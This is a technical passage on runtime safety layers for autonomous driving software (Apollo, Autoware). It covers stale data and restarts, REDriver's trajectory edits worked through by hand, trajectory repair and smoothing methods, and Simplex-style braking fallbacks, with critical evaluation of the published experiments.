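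A Tesla recall shows how irregular data can lead to unwanted braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes an update released on 23 October 2021 to a limited group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software. When a car woke from a standby mode in which one of two chips was asleep, the update caused a communication fault between the chips. The neural networks processing video on the chip that had been asleep then ran less consistently than they should have. When other vehicles were nearby, the software could wrongly assign them negative velocities, which could trigger collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

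Drivers began to report the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, Tesla disabled collision warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or both. By the evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight, began releasing it on Monday morning and switched the safety features back on. Tesla counted 11,704 cars in its first filing, on 29 October, and 11,728 in an amended filing in December. It received 39 reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

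The filings don't explain how the irregular processing produced negative velocities, or how old any of the data was. Processing images in the wrong order can produce them. Software can estimate a vehicle's velocity from its change in position between two images. If it processes the later image first, a car driving forwards at 20 metres per second appears to be driving backwards at the same speed. *ROS 2 Agnocast* (2025), which describes a faster way to pass messages in ROS 2, treats the need for software to observe events in the order they occurred as a timing requirement separate from freshness. Sequence counters can enforce that order.

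The unwanted braking came from Tesla's ordinary emergency braking function, so this case did not involve a policy layer either. A policy layer that could brake and relied on the same velocities would have been exposed to the same fault, even if its rule about when to brake was correct.

### Changes between the check and the use

The stack keeps running while the layer checks a trajectory. If the layer sends the controller only an approval message, the planner may publish a new trajectory before the message arrives, and the controller would then follow a trajectory that the layer hasn't checked. The simplest defence is to pass on the checked trajectory itself, as Autoware's planning validator does.

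A layer that writes values must also check that the values it read are still current. Suppose it reads version 51 of the planned speeds and calculates a correction. If the planner has produced version 52 by the time the layer is ready to write, the layer discards its correction and starts again. The version check and the write must happen as one indivisible step, or the version could change between them.

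If the layer needs 150 milliseconds to compute a correction and the planner publishes a new version every 100, the version check rejects every correction. The layer therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback for when it reaches that limit. The check also covers only the value that the layer is about to change. The planned speeds may still be at version 51 when the car in front has begun to brake, so the layer must also check the versions or ages of the other values it used.

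A version check doesn't help when the change happens on the road, such as when a light turns yellow just after the layer approves a plan. The policy needs a margin to handle such changes, like the one in the earlier red-light condition.

A delay can also make a check reject a safe decision. In an early version of *DrivingBench*, the car moved 2.4 metres while the AI model was planning a turn. The car's steering no longer matched the start of the planned path, so the software rejected a valid turn. Ramabadran and colleagues then tried attaching each path to the car's current position. This stopped the rejections but hid the delay, so the model couldn't account for it. In the final version, commands take effect when the software accepts them, and the model has access to the age of its information.

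### Edits that leave dependent values unchanged

Driving software calculates many of its values from other values. If a layer changes one value without updating the related values, the stack's data becomes inconsistent. In Apollo, for example, the planner reads the prediction module's copy of the obstacle data, so if the layer corrects an obstacle's position after the prediction module has read it, the planner never receives the correction. Changing a single point of a planned trajectory causes a similar problem, which the next section covers.

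If the planner and the layer use different braking limits, the gaps they require can differ by many metres. Suppose a wet road reduces the car's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared. If only the layer has the new figure, the planner keeps aiming for a gap of 40.4 metres while the layer requires 58.8, so the layer intervenes repeatedly even though both programs are calculating correctly. If only the planner has the new figure, the layer would approve a gap 18.4 metres too short.

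Hoffmann and colleagues warn their checker before the car loses its brakes. Vehicles have protection mechanisms that shut down parts of the car to prevent damage. A battery management system, for example, disconnects the motor's power supply if a cell's voltage gets too high. In their design, these mechanisms share their internal state with the checker, which uses a table or a prediction to estimate how much longer the car can brake.

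If the car can't stop within that time at its normal braking rate, it has to brake harder, at v/T, where v is its speed and T is the time left. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds to stop. If it will lose its brakes in 4 seconds, it has to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If it will lose them in 2 seconds, it has to brake at 10 metres per second squared, and if it can't brake that hard, the checker has to look for an evasive manoeuvre.

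When a protection mechanism changes, the software follows a fixed sequence. It updates the car's limits, recalculates the RSS values, checks the current situation and responds to any danger. It then asks the planner for a new plan under the new limits and checks that plan too. In general, a system can avoid using outdated values by recomputing everything that depends on a changed value before acting on any of it.

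The researchers tested the design in CARLA with a battery fault. The system predicted the fault one second before the shutdown, just as the car was about to overtake. With the shared information, the car braked in its lane and stopped before the shutdown. With ordinary RSS, it began to overtake and had left its lane when the shutdown locked its wheels. The demonstration is useful, but one second is very little warning. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car can stop in that time only from 29 km/h or less. The test also assumed that the prediction was correct.

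Hoffmann and colleagues' method has two further problems. It shares the time until the brakes fail, not a lower braking figure, so its checker would not increase the gap from 40.4 to 58.8 metres on a wet road. The printed formulas for steering and throttle appear to contain a mistake. They multiply each normal limit by a factor that is 0 when nothing is wrong and 1 when the function is completely unavailable, so a healthy car would be unable to steer. Anyone who builds on the paper should correct this first.

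Recomputing also requires a complete list of dependencies. In Hoffmann and colleagues' system, each value's specification lists its inputs and how old they may be, and the software generates its age checks from those lists. Designers could use the same lists to find the values that an edit affects. But the lists omit undeclared dependencies, such as a module's use of its own private copy of the braking limit. Recomputing also takes time, so the layer has to check the ages of its inputs again before it uses the results.

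### Clearing old state after a restart

The TuSimple crash strongly supports deleting stored commands whenever the system restarts or a person takes over. A policy layer also has to delete other stored data, such as pending overrides, snapshots and any record of settings it has left in force. Clearing its own memory may not be enough, because old data can survive in shared memory. In He and Shi's system, a program that crashes can reconnect to its shared memory and resume without a restart of the whole stack. The last frame from before the crash can still be there, so the program has to check the timestamp before using it.

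Deleting everything can be dangerous too. If the layer restarts while it is holding the car at 30 km/h in fog, removing the limit would let the car speed up before the layer rechecks the weather. In the test by Pham and colleagues, the car stopped permanently after the tracking software lost its records of vehicles that were still there. A safer approach is to store active limits outside the layer, each with its own expiry time, and to keep them until the layer has checked its policies against new data. Commands to steer or accelerate should not carry over after a restart.

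If the layer resets its sequence counter to zero when it restarts, a receiver that accepts only rising numbers will reject every message it sends. Each message can also carry a second number that changes with every restart, which solves this and lets the receiver reject messages left over from before the restart.

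## Correcting a planned trajectory

A policy layer that finds a bad plan can change the plan instead of braking hard. REDriver, the Apollo policy layer from the earlier red-light example, works this way. Sun and colleagues describe its method in enough detail to work through by hand, and doing so reveals a serious problem with the resulting plan.

### Scoring the plan

REDriver receives each trajectory before the controller does. It combines the trajectory with Apollo's predictions about traffic lights and other road users, then calculates a robustness score, which measures how far the plan is from breaking a rule. A score of zero or less means the plan breaks the rule.

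For a simple comparison, the score is the margin. If the limit is 90 km/h and the highest planned speed is 85, the score is 5. Longer rules combine the scores of their parts:

- "A and B" takes the lower score, because both parts must hold.
- "A or B" takes the higher score, because one part is enough.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.
- "Always A" takes the lowest score over all time steps, and "eventually A" takes the highest.

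For a car going straight on, the earlier red-light formula holds whenever the light isn't red, the car is at least 2 metres from the line, or it slows to below 0.5 metres per second in time. The score at each moment is therefore the highest of three numbers. Sun and colleagues give the final scores, and the parts follow from their formulas:

| Time (s) | Light is not red | At least 2 m away | Slows in time | Score |
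| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 42.00 | −5.63 | 42.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 28.66 | −4.94 | 28.66 |
| 4 | 2 | 17.17 | −4.59 | 17.17 |
| 6 | 2 | 6.15 | −3.39 | 6.15 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.75 | −3.39 | 0 |

The lowest score is 0, so the plan breaks the rule.

The second column looks odd because REDriver stores the colours yellow, green and red as 0, 1 and 2. The score for "not red" is the difference between the colour's number and 2. The final score therefore compares metres, metres per second and arbitrary colour codes as if they had the same unit.

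When the light is red, the second column is 0, so the score can't fall below 0. A plan to cross the line at 20 metres per second would score 0, the same as this plan to cross at about 4. A car waiting properly at a red light, 1 metre from the line, scores only 0.5, because a stationary car can satisfy the speed condition by at most 0.5 metres per second.

### From a score to an edit

Predictions can be wrong, so REDriver also corrects plans that come close to breaking a rule. It acts when the score is at or below a threshold, θ, so a higher θ makes the layer more cautious. The worked example uses θ = 10.

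The layer goes through the plan in time order and stops at the first step that scores below 10. This is the 6-second point, which scores 6.15.

Next, it has to choose which value to change there. It calculates a gradient for each value, meaning how much the score would change if that value changed slightly. Ordinary minimum and maximum functions switch abruptly from one input to another, which makes gradients awkward, so REDriver replaces them with smooth approximations. For the maximum, it uses

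max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/a) ln(e^(ax₁) + … + e^(axₙ)),

with a = 10. A larger a makes the approximation closer.

The gradient is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line and 0.5 for the distance to the junction, because the two distances are the same in the example and share the effect equally. The gradient for speed is less than a ten-millionth, because the score takes the highest of the three parts, and at 6 seconds the distance part is far above the speed part. REDriver therefore changes the car's position, although a driver in the same situation would change the speed.

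The size of the change is the missing score divided by the gradient:

(10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres.

REDriver changes the planned position at 6 seconds from 35.85 to 28.15 metres along the road and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

The new score at 6 seconds is 13.85, well above the target of 10. Moving the car changes both distances at once, so moving it 3.85 metres would have been enough. REDriver halves an excessive change only when the change lowers the score, so it doesn't correct this overshoot.

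### Checking the edited plan

The table compares the edited plan with the original and with a simple alternative, in which the car brakes evenly from the start and stops at the line, 44 metres along the road.

| Time (s) | Original position (m) | Original speed (m/s) | REDriver's position (m) | REDriver's speed (m/s) | Even braking: position (m) | Even braking: speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
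| 0 | 0 | 7.01 | 0 | 7.01 | 0 | 7.01 |
| 2 | 13.34 | 6.13 | 13.34 | 6.13 | 12.90 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 24.83 | 5.44 | 24.83 | 5.44 | 23.57 | 4.78 |
| 6 | 35.85 | 5.09 | **28.15** | 5.09 | 32.01 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 44.75 | 3.89 | 44.75 | 3.89 | 38.21 | 2.54 |

In REDriver's version, the car covers 3.32 metres between 4 and 6 seconds, an average of 1.7 metres per second. It covers 16.6 metres in the next two seconds, an average of 8.3 metres per second. The listed speeds are still about 5 and 4 metres per second, so the positions and speeds contradict each other.

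No ordinary car could follow these positions. Starting at 5.44 metres per second, it would have to stop within 3.32 metres, then accelerate at about 8.3 metres per second squared. It would cross the line at around 16 metres per second (58 km/h), compared with about 4 metres per second in the original plan.

The edit also fails to fix the violation. At 8 seconds, the light is red and the planned position is still 0.75 metres past the line, so the whole plan still scores 0. Sun and colleagues prove that an edit always raises the score, but the calculation behind the edit covers only the part of the plan up to the edited point.

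REDriver gives two reasons for changing so little. The first is that it treats Apollo's planner and controller as black boxes. Keeping positions, speeds and accelerations consistent would require a full physical model, which the paper describes as essentially equivalent to rebuilding the planner. This overstates the work involved. The evenly braked plan above can be computed with one line of school physics, and several of the newer methods described below produce consistent plans without access to the planner's code.

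The second and better reason is that Apollo keeps producing new plans from fresh data, so the effects of an edit don't accumulate. The car will probably have a new plan long before it reaches the 6-second point, and as it gets closer to the line, REDriver will edit points nearer to the car. But each new plan may bring a new contradiction between the positions and the speeds, and the controller has to compromise between them. The result depends on how the controller works, which REDriver treats as unknown.

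The example exaggerates the size of the edits, which averaged less than 1 metre in the tests. But real trajectories have far more points, so even a small change can be abrupt. If the points are 0.1 seconds apart, moving one back by half a metre lowers the implied speed by 5 metres per second just before it and raises it by the same amount just after.

### The tests on Apollo

Despite these problems, REDriver often made Apollo obey the law in simulation. Sun and colleagues replayed situations in which Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic rules. The main experiment tested compliance with the law on traffic lights at three junctions, with 100 runs for each setting. The table shows the number of runs in which the car obeyed the law and, in brackets, the share of plans that REDriver changed.

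| Setting | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 7.0 alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| θ = 0 | 73 (5.1%) | 26 (2.5%) | 41 (9.0%) |
| θ = 0.2 | 85 (4.2%) | 85 (2.8%) | 46 (8.9%) |
| θ = 0.6 | 98 (6.1%) | 91 (3.0%) | 55 (8.1%) |
| θ = 0.9 | 99 (7.5%) | 96 (3.6%) | 42 (7.8%) |
| θ = 1.0 | 80 (17.3%) | 35 (42.6%) | 43 (52.1%) |

The improvements at the first two junctions are far too large to be chance. At the T-junction, REDriver's best result was 55 passes in 100 runs, against 45 in 100 for Apollo alone. That difference could easily be chance, especially since 55 was the best result from 13 thresholds. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued a separate stop command, which overrides the planned trajectory. When it did, REDriver's edits had no effect. The stop command should take priority, because it exists to prevent crashes.

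At the first two junctions, Apollo was failing because it stopped at green lights when it had room to pass, and REDriver succeeded by making it drive on. At the double-lined junction, the average journey fell from 71 to 45 seconds. These results show that changing a trajectory can alter what the car does, but they provide little evidence about whether REDriver can stop a car that is about to run a red light. Making a stopped car enter a junction is also riskier than making a car stop, because the planner may have stopped for a good reason that the policy omits, and the layer could then push the car into danger.

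The most useful result for a designer is that raising θ from 0.9 to 1.0 at the single-direction junction cut the passes from 96 to 35 and raised the share of changed plans from 3.6% to 42.6%. Sun and colleagues explain that many valid plans score exactly 1, so at that threshold the layer starts to change them unnecessarily.

The colour codes probably explain why so many plans score 1. When a car crosses the line on green, the red-light rule scores the difference between the codes for green and red, which is 2 − 1 = 1. If so, the drop comes from how the colours were numbered, not from how the car drives. Under the same formula, REDriver tries to correct a car waiting properly at a red light whenever θ is 0.5 or higher. A team that builds on this method should score each part of a rule in comparable units and run the layer on ordinary legal driving to learn which scores are normal.

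The worked example's θ of 10 is also far above the tested range of 0 to 1.2. The 6-second point scored 6.15, so it would not have triggered a correction at any tested setting.

REDriver took about 2 milliseconds on average, and always less than 12, to check and correct a plan. This was between 4% and 6.4% of the time Apollo needed to produce the plan.

A wider experiment covered 14 clauses of traffic law. REDriver succeeded with seven, meaning that the vehicle obeyed the clause in more than half of the runs. The other seven needed functions that the simulator lacked, such as fog lights. Apollo alone always stayed below half in these scenarios. REDriver raised compliance by 30 to 56 percentage points, although a rise from 49% to 51% would have been enough to count as success. Each figure comes from the threshold θ that worked best in those same runs, so a fair test would choose θ on one set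 of scenarios and measure the result on another.

Like the μDrive tests, the REDriver tests replay known failures, so they can't show how often REDriver would make a good plan worse. They also assume accurate perception. In an abstract for their later FixDrive system, Sun and colleagues write that repairing trajectories at run time lacks transparency and should be a last resort.

*ADReFT* (2025), a learned repair method, has a better set of measures. It counts the cases that the repair fixes and the cases it makes worse, and measures how far each repair departs from the original decision. Its tests still give the driving software perfect perception.

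### Keeping the first part and replacing the rest

A drivable correction usually has to change every later point in the plan, because a car that brakes now will be further back from then on. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that keeps the first part of the plan and replaces the rest. Like REDriver, it sits between the planner and the controller and works with any planner.

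The layer first finds when the plan would break a rule. It then uses simple manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering, to estimate the last moment at which the car could leave the plan and still comply.

A car may be able to comply with a rule in several ways. If it is too close to the car in front, it can slow down or change lanes. A logic solver finds one combination of conditions that would satisfy the rule, and the layer tests whether the car can achieve it. If it can't, the solver finds another. In a stop-sign example, the solver's first combination matched no manoeuvre because it concerned the past. The second required the car to stay behind the line, which it could do by braking.

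The layer then calculates the ranges of positions and speeds that the car could reach at each later moment while following the rule and avoiding collisions. Within these ranges, an optimiser finds a smooth trajectory that stays within the car's limits on acceleration and jerk. The calculated ranges are slightly too wide, so the layer checks the finished trajectory against the rule again and passes it on only if it complies. REDriver has no such check, and the trajectory in its worked example would have failed it.

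In the red-light example, the method's result depends on how hard the car may brake. With a limit of 8 metres per second squared, the car could follow the original plan until about 7.5 seconds and then stop in the last metre. With a limit of 1.5, it would have to leave the plan just before 6 seconds. Lin and colleagues suggest using stricter limits in this step, and a policy layer should do so, because a plan that depends on full braking has no margin for a wet road or a late message.

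Starting late has other drawbacks. In one scenario in *Safety Metric Aware Trajectory Repairing for Automated Driving* (2024), an existing repair method began so close to an obstacle that it couldn't find a path within the limit on sideways acceleration. In tests by Lin and colleagues, starting late made driving smoother at stop lines but less smooth at junctions where the car had to give way.

They compared their method with two planners that start again from scratch, using 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic:

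| Method | Motorway distance and speed rules | Stop-line rule | Priority rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Replanning with an optimiser | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Replanning by sampling trajectories | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

The repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96% of cases took less than 200. That is over 50 times as long as REDriver takes, though the two teams used different computers and the repair software is written in Python, a slow language. In that time, a car at 20 metres per second travels 2.3 metres, so the layer has to account for the delay when it sets the new trajectory's starting point.

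Repair failed in a quarter of the priority cases. Some had no legal solution because the recorded driver was already committed to breaking the rule. Others failed because the method's approximations were too crude for complicated junctions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the layer still needs a fallback for when repair fails.

The layer was also tested in a Volkswagen van running Autoware, with a planner that ignored stop lines. The van correctly stopped just before the line, but waited about 5 seconds instead of 3 because processing the sensor data slowed the computer down. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, although it covers only one simple manoeuvre.

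### Smoothing the whole plan

Endpoint-Constrained Optimization (ECO) keeps the last point of the plan and changes all the points before it, which is almost the reverse of REDriver's edit. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method for learned driving models, which often produce plans with small jumps between points.

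ECO also holds the car's last few actual positions fixed, so that the new plan continues smoothly from the car's current motion. It then minimises a weighted sum of abrupt changes between points, sharp turns, and distance from the original plan. It typically takes 21 milliseconds.

Inconsistent points can make a model drive much worse. In VaVAM's plans, 44% of points broke a limit on acceleration, turning or jerk. ECO removed all these violations while barely changing how far the plans were from human driving, yet VaVAM's driving score in 34 simulated scenes rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. Across two simulators, ECO improved the overall scores of all six models tested.

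To find out why, the researchers gave 1,500 pairs of original and smoothed plans to the same simulated controller. The smoothed plans were easier to follow overall, but the error at the first point hardly changed, so the benefit came from the whole plan, not just its next point. This weakens the argument that a contradiction several seconds ahead is harmless because a new plan will soon replace it, at least for controllers that look that far ahead.

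ECO isn't a policy layer, though. It has no traffic rules and ignores other road users. For two of the models, the simulator's overall score improved but the no-collision score fell noticeably, in one case from 44 to 38. ECO also can't add a stop, because it keeps the last point of the planned trajectory. In the red-light example, it would produce a smooth plan that ends 0.75 metres past the line.

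If ECO ran after REDriver, it would probably undo much of REDriver's edit as well. The moved point creates the kind of jump that ECO removes, and ECO gives little weight to staying close to the plan it receives.

Autoware's *Trajectory Optimizer* can cause a similar conflict. It smooths the positions and then recalculates each speed as the distance from the previous point divided by the time step. REDriver leaves out this recalculation, but adding it wouldn't fix the edited plan. The speeds recalculated from the unsmoothed positions would be 1.7 metres per second at 6 seconds and 8.3 at 8 seconds. These speeds would be consistent with the positions, but the car would cross the line faster than before.

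The recalculation also discards speeds set earlier, except near stops that the software detects. If a policy layer enforces a fog limit by lowering the planned speeds without moving the positions, and the optimiser runs afterwards, it calculates the old speeds again from the positions. The layer should move the positions too, or send the limit to the separate speed cap that Autoware applies later. The optimiser also assumes by default that points are 0.1 seconds apart, so if they are 0.2 seconds apart, it doubles the speeds without warning.

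Autoware's developers want the optimiser to change the trajectory as little as possible so that engineers can work out whether the planner or the optimiser caused a problem. They can do this if each point in the output corresponds to one in the input. A policy layer can make this easier by recording every trajectory before and after editing it.

### Editing the right part of the right plan

A correction also has to affect the points that the controller uses. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), where "policy" means a driving model, describes a hazardous scene from real driving logs. A second network adjusted the model's trajectory only three times. Most of the changes were to the points 1.0 and 1.5 seconds ahead, because the controller aims for the point 1 second ahead. Changing only the point 6 seconds ahead would have no immediate effect on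 such a controller.

Some systems avoid editing a trajectory by generating several and choosing one that follows the rules, which works only if at least one of them does. In an example from *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), roadside equipment sends the car the boundaries of the area a red light closes. Every trajectory proposed by an existing model, SparseDrive, entered that area, so ranking them again couldn't help. The paper's method adds a penalty for entering the area while it searches a wider range of possible movements, and it finds trajectories that comply with the light. The selector planned for Autoware could face the same problem if all the planners propose similar trajectories.

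During a longer correction, such as driving around an obstacle, a layer that calculates a new correction for every plan may keep switching from one correction to another. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks a recovery trajectory once, fixes it to positions on the road and then follows it through several stages. Simpler checks keep running with new sensor data and can interrupt the manoeuvre. The original planner takes over again once one of its proposals passes the full check. This prevents constant restarts, but safety during the manoeuvre depends on the simpler checks.

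| Method | What it keeps | What it changes | Typical time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REDriver | Everything except one time step | Usually one value | 2 ms | Positions and speeds can contradict each other |
| Lin and colleagues | The plan up to the branching point | Everything after it | 114 ms | Fails in a quarter of priority cases |
| ECO | The last point and the car's recent positions | All points in between | 21 ms | Can't add a stop and ignores other road users |
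| Autoware's optimiser | The first three points and any detected stops | Other positions, then speeds | No figure | Can erase speed corrections made earlier |

Of the four methods, Lin and colleagues' is the best starting point for a policy layer because it is the only one that both applies traffic rules and checks its own result. A smoother can still be useful, but it should run before the final policy check. Autoware's planning validator already runs after smoothing, but it would need to check rules such as the red-light policy too, because a smooth, physically possible trajectory can still cross the line on red.

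## Braking, asking for a new plan and handing control back

When a plan can't be repaired, the policy layer needs a fallback and a rule for when to return control to the normal planner.

### The Simplex design

Many fallbacks use Simplex, a design from the 1990s in which a switch transfers control from a more capable controller to a simple one when danger is near. Engineers cannot fully verify the capable controller, which may be a learned driving model, but they have verified the simple one, which may do no more than brake to a stop.

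The switch must act while the simple controller can still keep the car safe. Bansal and colleagues define this using a set of states, each of which includes the car's position and speed. In every state in the set, the simple controller must have a safe action that keeps the car in the set. If the car starts in the set and the switch always acts before the car leaves it, the simple controller can keep the car safe indefinitely.

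For a stationary obstacle, the set contains every state in which the car can still brake to a stop in time. Before the switch lets the capable controller drive for another T seconds, it has to make sure that the car will still be in the set afterwards:

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b ≤ s

Here v is the car's speed, s is the distance to the obstacle, a is the strongest acceleration the capable controller might command, and b is the fallback's braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 4 and a check every 0.1 seconds, s must be at least 53.0 metres. The braking distance alone is 50 metres, so a switch that waited until the car was 50 metres away could act too late.

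### The fallbacks in Apollo and Autoware

Apollo's fallback is Guardian, the module between the controller and the vehicle. According to *Guardian 安全守护模块*, a Chinese-language guide to the module's code, Guardian runs every 10 milliseconds and triggers if Monitor reports a fault that requires a safe stop, or if Guardian has received no status message from Monitor for more than 2.5 seconds.

Guardian then sets the throttle to zero, turns the steering straight ahead and applies 25% of the braking force, or 50% if Monitor has requested an emergency stop. The code still contains the Apollo 3.0 rule that makes the braking depend on the ultrasonic sensors, but a temporary addition makes Guardian ignore those sensors.

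At 20 metres per second, a car travels 50 metres before the 2.5-second time-out expires. Steering straight ahead is also dangerous on a bend. If the bend's radius is 200 metres, the car drifts a metre off its line within 20 metres. Guardian makes a "straight stop". *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI on a proposed international standard, lists this separately from an "in-lane stop".

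If the controller stopped working, Guardian would keep sending the vehicle the controller's last command every 10 milliseconds until Monitor reported the fault.

Guardian also has no minimum braking time. It rechecks its triggers every cycle and returns control as soon as they clear. If status messages arrived only every 3 seconds, it would brake for the last half-second of each gap and release the brakes when the next message came.

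Autoware's *fail safe* documentation describes three minimal-risk manoeuvres, which bring the car to a safe state after a fault: an emergency stop that brakes as hard as possible, a comfortable stop, and pulling over. The standard launch configuration uses only the two stops. By default, Autoware can switch from a comfortable stop to an emergency stop but not back.

The handler that starts these manoeuvres relies on regular messages about which driving modes are available. If none arrives for 0.5 seconds, Autoware makes an emergency stop. It allows only 0.01 seconds for a response when it starts or cancels a manoeuvre. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres during the half-second time-out, compared with 50 metres during Guardian's. But a brief computing delay is more likely to trigger the shorter time-out, which makes the car brake as hard as possible.

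According to Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* documentation, the command gate also limits abrupt changes when autonomous driving resumes. Other software can request a minimal-risk manoeuvre, so a policy layer doesn't need to send its own brake commands through this gate. According to Autoware's *operation mode* documentation, one type of request also makes autonomous mode unavailable. In the standard configuration, this mode is available only if diagnostics for the map, localisation, planning, perception, control, vehicle and system are all in order.

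According to the *mrm handler* documentation from TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, the handler has a default recovery limit of 5 seconds. If an emergency lasts longer, the handler does not return to normal. A separate setting, off by default, prevents any return to normal. The interface for asking a person to take over is not yet available, so developers should treat any state other than normal as a request for manual driving, according to Autoware's *Vehicle operation* page.

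### Asking the planner to try again

The safety layer of Bansal and colleagues requests a new plan before it brakes. The request specifies the constraint that the first plan broke, for example by giving the location of an obstacle the planner missed.

The researchers prove that the action the layer finally chooses always satisfies the constraints. The proof assumes that every action the check approves satisfies the constraints, that the set of states described above exists and the car starts in it, and that the layer operates only under the conditions for which engineers verified it, such as below a maximum speed. In their design for cars, the guarantee also requires that the sensors work correctly and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car.

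The theorem sets no time limit on the second attempt, and the car keeps moving while the planner works. If waiting for a new plan raises T from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in the formula above, the car needs 65.4 metres instead of 53.0. A layer that allows a retry therefore has to reject the first plan earlier.

The theorem also covers only one action at a time. The second assumption guarantees only that braking keeps the car in the safe set, not that the planner's actions do. A plan could satisfy a badly chosen constraint now and still take the car to a state from which it can no longer stop. The constraints must therefore require each approved plan to leave the car in the safe set.

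In nuPlan, a simulator for testing planners, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) in which the planner initially missed an obstacle. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car got close enough to the obstacle for the layer to brake. By contrast, in an experiment in the CARLA simulator, the car completed no runs because replanning came too late or not at all.

That comparison is unfair to the CARLA set-up. The end-to-end driving model there, TransFuser++, cannot accept constraints, so the layer could not request a new plan. The researchers had also recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. Each run ended at the first full stop. The experiment does show that the braking works, since the car crashed in all 10 runs without the safety layer and in none with it. A fair test would run the same planner in nuPlan with and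 without the retry.

### Using learned outputs in the safety layer

Bansal and colleagues let this safety layer use a machine-learned output, such as the stack's lane positions, only if the output neither feeds into nor depends on the function that the layer checks. They exclude the output of an earlier processing stage that supplies the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the layer. They also exclude outputs calculated from the detector's results, because using them would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

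When the layer uses lane positions, it can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignore anything further away. In CARLA, the researchers placed an obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's path. The car completed 7 of 10 runs when the layer used lane positions and 1 of 10 when it did not. The car did not hit the obstacle in any run.

If the lane positions are wrong, the layer may ignore an obstacle directly ahead. Suppose lane and obstacle detection both fail. The lane fault has a 10% chance of causing unsafe driving directly, and the obstacle fault has a 50% chance. The lane fault also has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. In the researchers' model, the total risk of unsafe driving is then 55% without a safety layer, 10% with a layer that ignores lane positions, and 32.5% with one that uses them.

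The researchers' rule doesn't establish how often lane and obstacle detection fail in the same scene. In an end-to-end network, the two may share many layers, so designers should measure how often they fail together before relying on the rule.

### Driving around the problem

*AutoAgent0* tries to find another manoeuvre before it brakes. A rule-based checker scores each of the driving model's plans for collisions, drivable area, progress and position in the lane. If none passes, a general-purpose AI model uses the camera images to choose from 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing, creeping forward or passing an obstacle on the left. Conventional software turns the choice into trajectories, which the checker also scores. If they all fail, the AI model receives the reasons and can choose again. It can be called at most three times per recovery attempt, and if no trajectory has passed by then, the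 car brakes.

The researchers added these parts one at a time to a driving model called SparseDriveV2 and tested each version on 200 simulated routes with unusual hazards:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Checker added, braking if all plans fail | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Better information about the scene added | 74.0% | 0.050 |
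| Recovery manoeuvres added | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Braking alone prevented most collisions but left many cars stuck. Adding the recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations but almost tripled the number of collisions.

The simulator also paused while the AI model chose a manoeuvre. Claude Opus 5, the default model, typically took 4.7 seconds to answer, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 94 metres in that time. On a real road, this method would suit a car that has already stopped safely and needs a way past an obstacle, but it could not replace emergency braking.

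The final braking does not have to pass the checker, and this exemption is needed because the checker would reject an emergency stop halfway through a lane change. A plan needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. A stop makes no progress, and if the car is also more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane, the highest possible score is 5/12, or about 0.417. A last resort needs its own check that ignores progress and tests, for example, whether the car can stop before an obstacle and whether the stopping place is safe.

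A related problem occurred when the researchers tested a layer based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with the same driving model. The layer requested braking as animals crossed the road, but the car followed the model's original plan because that plan had a higher score. The car braked later and still collided. A safety fallback should be able to replace the original plan even when it scores lower.

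*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) covers commands that are safe for now but would make the mission fail, such as a route that enters a restricted area or uses too much of the remaining fuel. A monitor predicts the effect of each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or unable to complete its mission. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

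In a simple motorway simulator with deliberately faulty commands, the success rate rose from 44% to 73% over 108 runs. A Simplex layer that checked only driving safety left it at 44%. Predicting four steps ahead instead of one reduced fallback interventions from about 17 to about 5 per run and raised the success rate from 52% to 72%.

The fallback was the weak point. It triggered in all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed but was not enough, and in 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety limit. The monitor never checks whether slowing down in the lane will be safe. Detection was late or absent in nine of these failures, so a better monitor would help in some cases, but a better fallback could help in more.

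The estimates of needless rejections are too uncertain to guide a design. They ranged from 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, with no clear trend for longer predictions. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one-sixth, so it probably included only about six runs per setting.

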